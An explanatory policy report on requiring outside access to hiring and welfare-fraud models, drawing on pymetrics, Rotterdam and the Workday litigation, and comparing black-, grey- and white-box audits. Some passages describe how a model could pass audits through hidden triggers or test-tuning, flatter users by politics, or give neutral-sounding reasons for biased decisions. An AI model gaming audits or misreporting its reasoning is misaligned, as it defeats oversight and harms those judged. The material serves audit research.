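# Requiring outside access to AI models used in hiring and sanctioning: audits, research access, trade secrets and security

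## What does outside access to a hiring or sanctioning model mean?

Many decisions about jobs, bail and welfare benefits now start from the output of a statistical model. A hiring model scores, ranks or filters job applicants. A sanctioning model informs a penalty or restriction, such as a sentence, a bail decision, a fraud investigation or a benefit cut. Usually one company (the vendor) builds and sells the model, and an employer, court or agency (the deployer) uses it to make decisions about people. Outside access means someone other than the vendor and deployer can examine the model, the records of its decisions or the paperwork behind it. So far, outsiders have largely depended on the holders of these materials to grant access voluntarily. The policy question is whether the law should give outsiders a right to examine the materials, and which ones it should cover.

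### From the vendor to the person judged

The vendor pymetrics screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how its tool worked. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model turned their gameplay into a score between 0 and 1. The employer saw "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. About 42% of applications scored below 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at anyone who wasn't recommended.

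From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a sanctioning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to score the Dutch city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for suspected fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the model took 315 inputs per person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' own assessments, and returned a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated people from the top tenth, on average about 1,000 a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes. Unlike the pymetrics cut-off, which passed or failed each applicant on their own score, a rule that takes the top tenth always puts somebody under suspicion, even if nobody has committed fraud.

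Vendors, employers and applicants each see different parts of the hiring process. A vendor like pymetrics holds the models, the gameplay data and the scores, and can follow one applicant from employer to employer. It may still lack data an auditor would want, such as applicants' race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and about 60% of applicants have none on file. The employer sees the recommendation and knows whom it hired, but normally doesn't know how the games became a score. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A rejected applicant sees only the games and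 the rejection.

In Rotterdam the deployer held far more. The city had the source code, the list of variables and the trained model file, and eventually gave all of them to journalists. The claimants knew less than the job applicants, who at least knew they had taken a test. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that few claimants realised an automated system had scored them. A story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund adds that the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them. A legal duty on deployers alone would have reached Rotterdam's model file, but an employer using pymetrics would have had little to hand over beyond a column of recommendations.

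### Who wants in

A regulator seeks access to find out whether a vendor or deployer has broken the law. Some regulators already have the power to audit algorithms, including Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and its Information Commissioner's Office (Groves, 2024, *Code & conduct*). That power does not by itself give them access to the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, by Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), describes regulators as having partial or full access to a system's internals. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigations after an incident, treats the outside regulator as the typical investigator who starts with only inputs and outputs and needs the holder's cooperation to see more. Both can be right, because the first describes the access a regulator may eventually get and the second describes the access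 it has at the start.

A commissioned auditor answers a narrower question, whether the system meets a stated standard. The company being audited often pays the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts such an auditor as independent only if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The auditor can test the model directly, or the company can run the tests and submit evidence for the auditor to check. Checking evidence is more efficient for large audits but protects less well against rubber-stamping. Terms for auditors vary. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor the company hires "external" and reserve "third-party" for one it did not hire, while Groves calls an audit the company commissions "second-party".

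Independent researchers, and journalists doing similar work, tend to ask questions that aren't in any standard. Bommasani and colleagues asked whether the same people get rejected everywhere when many employers use the same screening vendor. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. No single employer could have noticed this, because each sees only its own applicants.

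A person judged by a model, or their lawyer, asks why it gave that score and whether the facts behind the score were correct. An audit showing that the tool treats groups equally on average does little to help a claimant whose file contains a wrong address. The claimant needs to see their own inputs and score. A lawyer alleging discrimination also needs everyone else's inputs and scores, because a disparity between groups cannot be seen in one person's file.

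### The types of access

Suppose an applicant to an employer using the games-based tool scores 0.47 and so misses the 0.5 cut-off.

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but not its internal workings. The auditor submits the applicant's gameplay and gets back "do not recommend", then changes one feature, such as reaction time, and submits it again. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. Because the auditor chooses the inputs, they can test the model on hypothetical applicants, and can do so before any employer uses the tool.

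Grey-box access adds some internal signals, in this case the score of 0.47. If a slower reaction time lowers the score to 0.31, an auditor who sees only the verdict will miss the effect, because the verdict is "do not recommend" both times. An auditor who sees the score will notice it. The line between grey-box and black-box access depends on the product. If the vendor sells employers the numerical score, then seeing that score is ordinary black-box access, and Cen and Alur classify the ratings of a hiring algorithm that way.

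White-box access is full access to the model's workings, including its code or its weights, the learned parameters that set how much each feature of the gameplay counts. An auditor with this access can calculate which features held the applicant at 0.47, which a black-box tester would have to infer from many trials. Someone with the weights can usually also copy the tool. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, which lets outsiders run any analysis they like on the model but not take its parameters away.

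Records access covers the inputs, scores and outcomes of real people the model has already assessed. Bommasani and colleagues had about 4.2 million such records, each with the date, position, gameplay features, score and recommendation. Records show how the tool treated the people who actually applied, which invented test cases cannot do. On their own, they do not show what would have happened if an applicant had applied elsewhere. To learn that, the researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked the vendor, pymetrics, to run them through 495 of its models, in effect adding black-box queries that the vendor ran for them.

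Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was built and is used, such as training data, documentation and internal tests. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to separate at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. An unrepresentative choice could skew the model, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and an auditor who saw only a result of 0.47 could not trace it back to that choice. Documents can also be sensitive to disclose. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial model.

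A trade secret is commercially valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A hiring vendor might claim that its model's weights, its choice of game features or its training method is a trade secret. Trade secret law determines when such a claim must give way to an inspection.

Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Cen and Alur propose black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more. Researchers also define the terms differently. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" to mean access to the deployer's logs and configuration without the model's internals, which is closer to records access than to seeing a score such as 0.47. Cen and Alur include source code in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues classify it as "outside-the-box" access. A statute that required "grey-box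 access" without defining it would invite a long dispute between vendor and auditor, so it would do better to list the items the auditor can access.

### The four-fifths rule

Once an auditor has records, the standard US check for group disparities takes a few lines of arithmetic. Say 300 white and 150 Black applicants go through the tool, and 150 of the white applicants and 54 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 50% and 36%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

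$$\frac{0.36}{0.50} = 0.72$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a failure. This tool fails.

A gap can also arise by luck, particularly with few applicants, so a significance test goes with the ratio. Bommasani and colleagues use a two-sample z-test. It starts by supposing that both groups share one underlying selection rate, estimated by pooling them: 204 of 450 applicants advanced, or 45.3%. It then asks how large a gap between the groups random variation would typically produce, given the size of each:

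$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.36}{\sqrt{0.453 \times 0.547 \times \left(\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{150}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.14}{0.050} \approx 2.8$$

The observed gap is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap above the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors about one time in twenty, and a gap of at least 2.8 about one time in two hundred.

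The ratio and the test can give different results. If the original example had a sixth as many applicants, with 25 of 50 white and 9 of 25 Black applicants advancing, the ratio would still be 0.72, but z would drop to about 1.1, and a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in four. If six more Black applicants had advanced in the original example, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the tool would pass on the ratio, but z would be about 2.0 and the gap would still be significant.

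The result also depends on which applicants are pooled together. Across all pymetrics applications, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test failed both the ratio and the significance test for Black applicants, even after a correction for multiple tests. An auditor could not have identified these positions without records of which job each person had applied for.

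Failing the rule draws scrutiny, as Groves notes, but does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps in a claim of disparate impact, meaning a practice that harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The plaintiff first shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An impact ratio of 0.72 provides only part of the proof needed for the first step.

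The federal basis for calculating impact ratios is uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability regardless of likely intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. If they are rescinded, New York City's own rules would still require auditors of hiring tools to calculate impact ratios.

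### The choices that make up an access regime

An access regime is the set of rules on who may examine a model, which parts they may examine, by what technical means, and with what duties. Those allowed could include regulators, auditors, researchers and the people the model is used to judge, and each group might get a different kind of access.

A mandate for outside access has to define which models it covers before it defines the types of access, and a single word can exclude some of them. In October 2026 a British MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it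 gave none of the figures. Yet the department has had an automated tool against false claims for benefit advances since 2021, and Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) found that it was still in use. In November IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was also testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making every decision. A mandate limited to models that refer people "directly" could miss both the tool and the model being tested.

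Outsiders might query the model through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), receive files, or visit a secure enclave, a controlled environment where they can run tests but cannot take the model or the data away. Both sides have duties, and for outsiders *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. The paper is about the most advanced general-purpose models, but none of these measures is specific to them. It also treats time as a separate part of access, because outside evaluators of such models sometimes get less than a week.

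The terms of the pymetrics study covered all of these questions. Five academics received the application records, and pymetrics ran extra scoring for them on request. They had the data until the end of 2025 and had to keep proprietary company information confidential. In return, pymetrics gave up any right to edit, restrict or veto the research. Pymetrics agreed to these terms by contract, but a mandate would have to impose them on vendors that would prefer to refuse.

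## Should access be required at all?

People disagree about whether the law should require unwilling vendors to give access. Groves wants governments to require independent audits. Farley and Lansang's *AI Auditing* (2025) also calls for this, and for government oversight of the auditors. Technology trade associations have opposed a much weaker proposal. SB 813, a California bill that the state Senate passed by 31 votes to 7, would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors, but a company would not be liable merely for failing to meet a standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists AI safety groups among the bill's supporters and "a variety of tech trade associations" among its opponents. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

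### What an applicant or claimant can check

A right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how it was made. If the decision was based on a model's score and only the vendor can examine the model, nobody on that person's side can show that the score was wrong. This argument assumes that the person has a right to challenge the decision, which few people would deny for a jail term or a benefit cut. A US employer generally owes a rejected applicant no explanation, so in hiring the argument rests on the narrower right not to be discriminated against.

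Even the narrower right is hard to use. In *Mobley v. Workday*, four job seekers are suing Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to manage applications. They allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which is open to applicants whom the tools "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge in November to break up the group, saying there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people in it. Applicants would struggle to supply that evidence because each employer decides which features to switch on.

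### Claims only the vendor can test

A vendor sells more if employers believe its tool is accurate and fair, and employers usually cannot test this themselves. The committee's analysis of SB 813 gives an old example of an algorithm that favored the company that built it. American Airlines built a flight-booking program and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. During a congressional investigation, the company's president defended this practice, saying it was the reason the company had built the program.

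Workday states in its "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, and the Mobley plaintiffs asked for the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that a magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026 because attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The grounds were that Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in public did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results to itself. A law requiring vendors to file their test data with a regulator would remove one of the grounds for that ruling, and an auditor with access to the model could run new tests without needing the privileged ones.

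This argument does not call for many outsiders. One competent regulator or auditor could check a vendor's claims, provided it published what it found.

### One vendor, many employers

A fault in a screening model can harm applicants at every firm that uses it, while a prejudiced hiring manager harms the people who apply to one firm. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns employers that courts may treat a shared screening system as a "unified policy" even when employers use it in different ways.

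Workday disputes this. It told the court that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures the features for itself. If so, a fault in one feature may spread less widely than the number of customers suggests. Checking this would require records from many employers, which the plaintiffs have struggled to get. The magistrate judge declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Meanwhile, some of the third parties that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. A mandate would have to specify who must provide the records.

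Researchers, not a regulator, found the pattern of repeated rejections at pymetrics, so this argument supports access for researchers as well as regulators. It applies less to an agency that runs its own model, but a vendor selling one risk score to many courts would raise the same problem.

### Access by invitation

Companies that expect a good result have the most to gain from inviting researchers in. Pymetrics is a partial exception because its results were mixed, but one vendor's candour is not evidence about the vendors that never volunteered. Vendors can also let an arrangement lapse or decline to repeat it after unfavourable findings.

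Outsiders who study a model without permission run legal risks. Farley and Lansang cite an auditor who collects data from websites automatically and whose biggest barrier was "probably legal", because the main US anti-hacking statute seemed to make it a crime to break a site's terms of service. A federal court refused in 2020 to apply the statute that way to research, but Farley and Lansang find that the worry persisted. Hiring models are even harder to study this way, because most can be reached only through an employer's account. Since regulators can often compel answers already, the unreliability of voluntary access is mainly a reason to give auditors and researchers their own right of access.

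### When the state imposes the penalty

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits, and that the official must state the reasons and the evidence for the decision. The argument for access extends that duty to decisions that rely on models, whether or not discrimination is involved. A risk score is not a reason unless somebody can say which facts produced it and whether they were true.

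An agency can reply that its model only picks people to investigate, while an official makes and explains the decision. But in Rotterdam an investigation could include a home search, and the official's explanation of the later decision would not show why the city had picked that person. The reply is stronger when a model leads only to a request for bank statements than when it produces a bail score that helps keep someone in jail.

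A claimant also cannot switch welfare offices the way an applicant can try another employer. A mandate is therefore easier to justify for sanctioning models than for hiring models. It is also easier to put into effect, because a public body can make access a condition of buying the model. However, the state owes its reasons to the person it penalizes. This duty justifies access for that person's lawyer or expert and for the court or regulator that hears the complaint, but not for academics.

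### Does liability already make deployers test?

An opponent of a mandate can point out that the law already punishes bad outcomes. An employer that would pay damages for using a discriminatory tool has a reason to test it, and may find a cheaper, better-targeted test than a legislature would prescribe. This incentive seems real. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, tell companies to keep auditing their hiring practices for disparate impact. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, published similar advice in August 2026, including that contracts should require vendors to cooperate during audits.

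The incentive works only if somebody brings cases, and the federal government has largely stopped doing so. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing all agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact liability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift injunctions they have already won. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its advice on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda also projected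 a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its guidelines on selection procedures, effective January 2027.

The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would weaken the incentive further if courts adopted it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and leaves liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. Under that standard, an employer would rarely need test results to defend a hiring model. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

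The opinion does not bind federal courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue. SHRM counts eight states that recognize disparate-impact liability under state law, including New York and New Jersey, which recently expanded it. Vendors may face more of this risk than before. An employment lawyer told SHRM that plaintiffs will generally sue the employer, but in June 2026 the judge in the Mobley case let claims proceed under California law on the theory that Workday is directly liable for its part in the screening.

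Relying on private suits rewards companies for testing in secret. Maatman and colleagues conclude from the privilege ruling that companies should run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers. A company that follows this advice learns whether its tool discriminates without its applicants finding out. The material that the Mobley plaintiffs did obtain included Workday's reports to the government on the make-up of its own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools. Those reports exist because of a 1966 rule, which the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to do so.

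Public bodies face even less risk of liability. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, which include many state and local agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact, which left enforcement to the federal departments that provide the money. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, lists five departments that have rescinded their disparate-impact rules, including the Agriculture Department, which funds food stamps. Claimants can still allege intentional discrimination or an unfair procedure, but the threat of a disparate-impact suit gives a US agency little reason to test a model it uses for sanctioning.

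The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into decisions based on race, an argument that could also count against audits themselves. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. A published impact ratio could create similar pressure. An access law without a pass mark would create less, but the office considers even a race-neutral change discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer with a bad ratio may therefore be unsure what it can lawfully do. That is a problem with the remedy and doesn't weaken the reasons for auditing. As the National Law Review notes, the same statistics can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC is prioritizing.

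### What it costs, and who pays

An audit costs roughly the same whether a vendor has ten clients or five hundred. If it costs €50,000, a vendor with ten clients has to recover €5,000 from each, while a vendor with five hundred has to recover €100. A mandate could therefore help large vendors by driving small ones out of the market.

The EU's AI Act treats hiring models and many welfare models as high-risk. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or about 2 to 4% of the system's value. The Act lets vendors of most such models verify their own compliance, however, so an outside audit could well cost more. Farley and Lansang expect audits to pay for themselves by building public trust and speeding up the technology. Even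 if they are right, a small vendor has to pay for the audit before that trust develops.

A legislature could exempt small vendors, but it would have to choose the measure of size carefully. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold suits the catastrophic risks he had in mind, but in hiring it would exempt almost every specialized screening model, including those of pymetrics, which processed millions of applications. The number of people a model is used to assess is a better measure. Resistance has also come from larger employment companies, according to one person Groves interviewed, who blamed their "quite heavy" lobbying for narrowing New York City's audit law.

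### Audits that reassure too much

A poor audit can be worse than none if employers and courts trust the certificate. Groves acknowledges that companies have long used audits for regulatory arbitrage, choosing a lenient check to avoid a stricter one. An audit does not oblige anyone to fix the problems it finds, and many kinds of harm have no standard test. One of the Mobley plaintiffs alleges that screening tools can pick up signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave. A tool could do this and still pass an audit of its impact ratios for race and sex. The danger is probably greater in sentencing, where a judge might give more weight to a score because the tool had passed an audit.

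Supervising the auditors, who are in short supply, can deal with some of this. SB 813 would let California suspend an auditor's registration for misrepresentations in a report or for a conflict of interest. But a regulator is unlikely to recheck every audit. Researchers with access to the same records could repeat the calculations and look for harms that the standard left out. The objection therefore supports wider access, as long as the law does not treat a passed audit as proof that the tool is lawful.

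### Compared with human judgement

No one audits a manager who reads résumés. If only models are inspected, an employer can avoid inspection by going back to having managers screen applicants, though their judgement is harder to check and may be no fairer.

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same fact about people but reaches a different conclusion. Human decisions are so ambiguous that the legal system often cannot tell whether anyone discriminated. A manager asked why an applicant was rejected may give a sincere but wrong answer, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different name on the résumé. An examiner can do that with a model, and can also check what data it learned from and what outcome its designers told it to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these benefits depend on legal requirements that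 open the process to examination. A follow-up, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), adds that algorithms as people use them today can increase the risk of discrimination. A model that no outsider can examine loses its main advantage over the manager, so the comparison with humans favours requiring access.

Requiring access could still lead some employers to drop their models and have managers decide instead, but the risk depends on the number of decisions. At five minutes each, the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position would take about 200 hours to read, so a large employer is unlikely to give up its model to avoid an audit, though a firm with thirty applicants might. Rotterdam could have picked the welfare recipients to investigate by lottery, which is easier to check than either a model or a caseworker's hunch. Judges can set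 bail without a score, and they usually have to give reasons that a higher court can review.

Human judgement is also open to inspection to some extent. The federal guidelines that the EEOC wants to rescind have applied to interviews and promotion procedures as well as tests. A legislature could keep that principle by requiring access to the records of any screening process above a certain size, whether a person or a model does the screening. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio for a manager's decisions as easily as for a model's. Only test queries and inspection of the weights would be specific to models, so an employer would gain much less by switching back to human screening.

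### Regulators only, or researchers too?

Regulators, unlike researchers, can order a company to change its model, and giving access only to regulators would ease vendors' fears about secrecy and security. If regulators examined these models often and published their findings, that would address most of the reasons for a mandate without giving anyone else access.

The EEOC's recent record is the main reason to doubt that they will. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission backed lead plaintiff Derek Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, and relied on its own guidance about AI in hiring. It later deleted the guidance. The investigations it closed in September 2025 included one into a complaint by Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver, who argued that the company's delivery quotas left no time for bathroom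 breaks and so harmed women more than men. As Maatman and colleagues recount, Cross sued the EEOC for dropping the investigation, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2025. The judge held that Cross had no standing to challenge the agency's decisions about what to investigate, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

A person who has to sue without an agency's help needs evidence. If the law gave access only to regulators, the right to collect that evidence would belong to an agency that may have stopped investigating. Researchers with their own statutory right of access could keep examining the models after the agency's priorities changed, and a plaintiff could use whatever they published.

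## How much can an auditor find at each level of access?

A right of access is only useful if it covers the material an auditor needs to answer their question. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit, and Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied that it works well. Each is right about some audit questions, and two studies of the hiring vendor pymetrics, one of its code and one of its records, help to show which.

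### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the number of possible inputs. Even a one-page résumé can vary in more ways than anyone could test, so an auditor has to guess which variations matter. A model that behaves normally except when the input contains one unusual phrase would probably pass the audit.

An outsider also can't study the system's parts separately. If a hiring product has a filter that removes some applications before the model reads them, a rejection by the filter looks the same from outside as a rejection by the model.

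The result depends on which inputs the auditor chooses to test, so it can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the flaw.

Auditors with only black-box access also struggle to explain a model's decisions. Changing one input at a time often fails to identify what caused a decision. Asking a language model why it rejected someone doesn't help much, because its stated reasons often don't match how it reached the answer. When a black-box test does find a fault, engineers get little more than a list of failed cases, and retraining the model on those cases may not fix the underlying problem.

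With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would change the output, and use that to search for failures instead of guessing. They can also check what information the model holds internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If its internal state contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than any number of test conversations. Outside-the-box access can show where a fault came from.

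Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers and general-purpose language models, and it applies less strongly to small models. The pymetrics software that outsiders inspected in 2020 used 64 features of an applicant's gameplay, so it had far fewer ways to behave unexpectedly than a model that reads free text.

### O'Neil's reply

O'Neil answered the five complaints in turn in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. To the complaint about the number of possible inputs, she replied that she uses all the historical data she can get, from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist on it, rather than inventing inputs. This lets her see how the system treated actual people.

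She agreed that black-box access hides the separate components but denied that this is a flaw. In her view, an audit is for finding out whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it can work out where. She doesn't care about a model's underlying reasoning as long as it consistently passes a good battery of tests. She accepted that black-box explanations are unreliable, since in her words explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense". She thinks auditors shouldn't help with repairs, because someone paid to fix problems has a reason to find more of them, or to find only the fixable ones.

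The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues mean queries that the auditor designs, while O'Neil relies mostly on access to records. If a law required "black-box access" and an API was enough to comply, auditors would not get the data O'Neil's method depends on.

### Detecting a disparity

O'Neil is right that auditors should look for disparities in the records. They can count how often a tool recommended Black and white applicants and compare the rates. They could not determine these rates from the model's weights alone, because the rates also depend on who applied.

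An auditor who gets access to records still needs enough of them to measure bias reliably. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia. In one test, the true gap between Black and white parolees was 7 percentage points. When the simulated auditor received 1,000 records, more than 10% of the samples showed bias against the wrong group. With 500 records, 25% did. The auditor was much less likely to miss very large disparities.

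Zaccour and colleagues also tested giving the auditor only totals for each group instead of individual records, with random noise added to protect privacy. With more than 5,000 people in the sample, the totals gave reliable answers even under strong privacy protection. A vendor therefore can't easily use privacy as a reason to withhold all its figures. But the auditor can use the totals only for the question they were compiled to answer, and has to trust whoever compiled them.

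### Finding the cause

Casper and colleagues are right about causes, and O'Neil doesn't really dispute it, but she leaves the job of finding them to the vendor. This works when the vendor accepts the audit's finding and wants to fix the model, but less well when the vendor denies the problem or blames the mix of applicants, because nobody outside the company can then check whether the vendor is right.

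The cause can also matter in court if a disparate-impact case depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether pymetrics had such an alternative, because they could not see how the company developed its models.

One examiner could measure any disparity from records and, if they found one, a different examiner could get the training data and the model. O'Neil's worry about conflicts of interest is a good reason to separate these two jobs, but it doesn't justify keeping the second inside the company.

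### Inputs nobody has tried

A new tool has no historical records, and an existing tool may behave differently for a new employer.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a test with unrealistic inputs can miss bias. They asked language models to screen job candidates and told them not to discriminate. In a simple test, the models treated candidates of different races and sexes almost equally. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Some models also inferred race from a college affiliation, so removing names from the résumés would not have solved the problem.

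This supports the complaint that results depend on the auditor's choice of inputs. But the researchers exposed the bias in commercial models such as GPT-4o by querying them, so the earlier tests needed only more realistic inputs. An auditor with the employer's prompts and a sample of real résumés could run a realistic test without seeing any weights. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have helped, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

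White-box access is more useful for finding failures that realistic inputs rarely trigger. If a screening tool handles millions of applications, a fault that affects one in ten thousand still affects hundreds of people, and a test of a few thousand queries could easily miss it.

### Checking a fix

Queries can show that a fix has failed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five language models on Japanese-format résumés. All five still favoured women when instructed to disregard each candidate's name and gender. An employer that relied on such an instruction could find this out without access to the model's internals.

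Karvonen and Marks did better by changing the model itself. As a language model reads a résumé, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these separately over text about Black candidates and text about white candidates, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that tracks race. If one group averages 4 along that direction and the other averages 2, the fix moves every candidate to 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. Across the open-weight models they tried, this typically cut the gap to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%. They found the direction using invented scenarios, but the fix also worked on real résumés.

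Karvonen and Marks needed white-box access to make this change but not to check it, since they measured success by comparing interview rates before and after. For a conventional hiring model, an auditor could query the old and new versions with past applicants' records and compare the impact ratios.

Neither check covers every future applicant. An auditor who suspects that the vendor has tuned the model to the test can keep the test cases secret or look for traces of race in the model's activations. Finding no traces would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a simple search may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. O'Neil recommends continued monitoring, which seems right for a model in daily use, whatever access the first auditor had.

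### An audit of the pymetrics code

Researchers have used both approaches to study the same vendor, pymetrics. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a summer 2020 audit of whether the company's software tested models for bias in the way its documentation described. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which it paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but only the Northeastern team did the audit.

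The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up. They had source code, internal documents and the notebooks (files that combine code with its results) behind seven finished models. Pymetrics chose five of these at random from its recent work, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. Only the seventh came with the data behind it, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

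The auditors found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly, that the models did not take race or sex as an input, and that every route through the code led to the bias test. They also tried to trick the software by manipulating the training data on a client's current employees, but it either removed the bias or failed to produce a model that passed the test.

The weakest point was that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a biased model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

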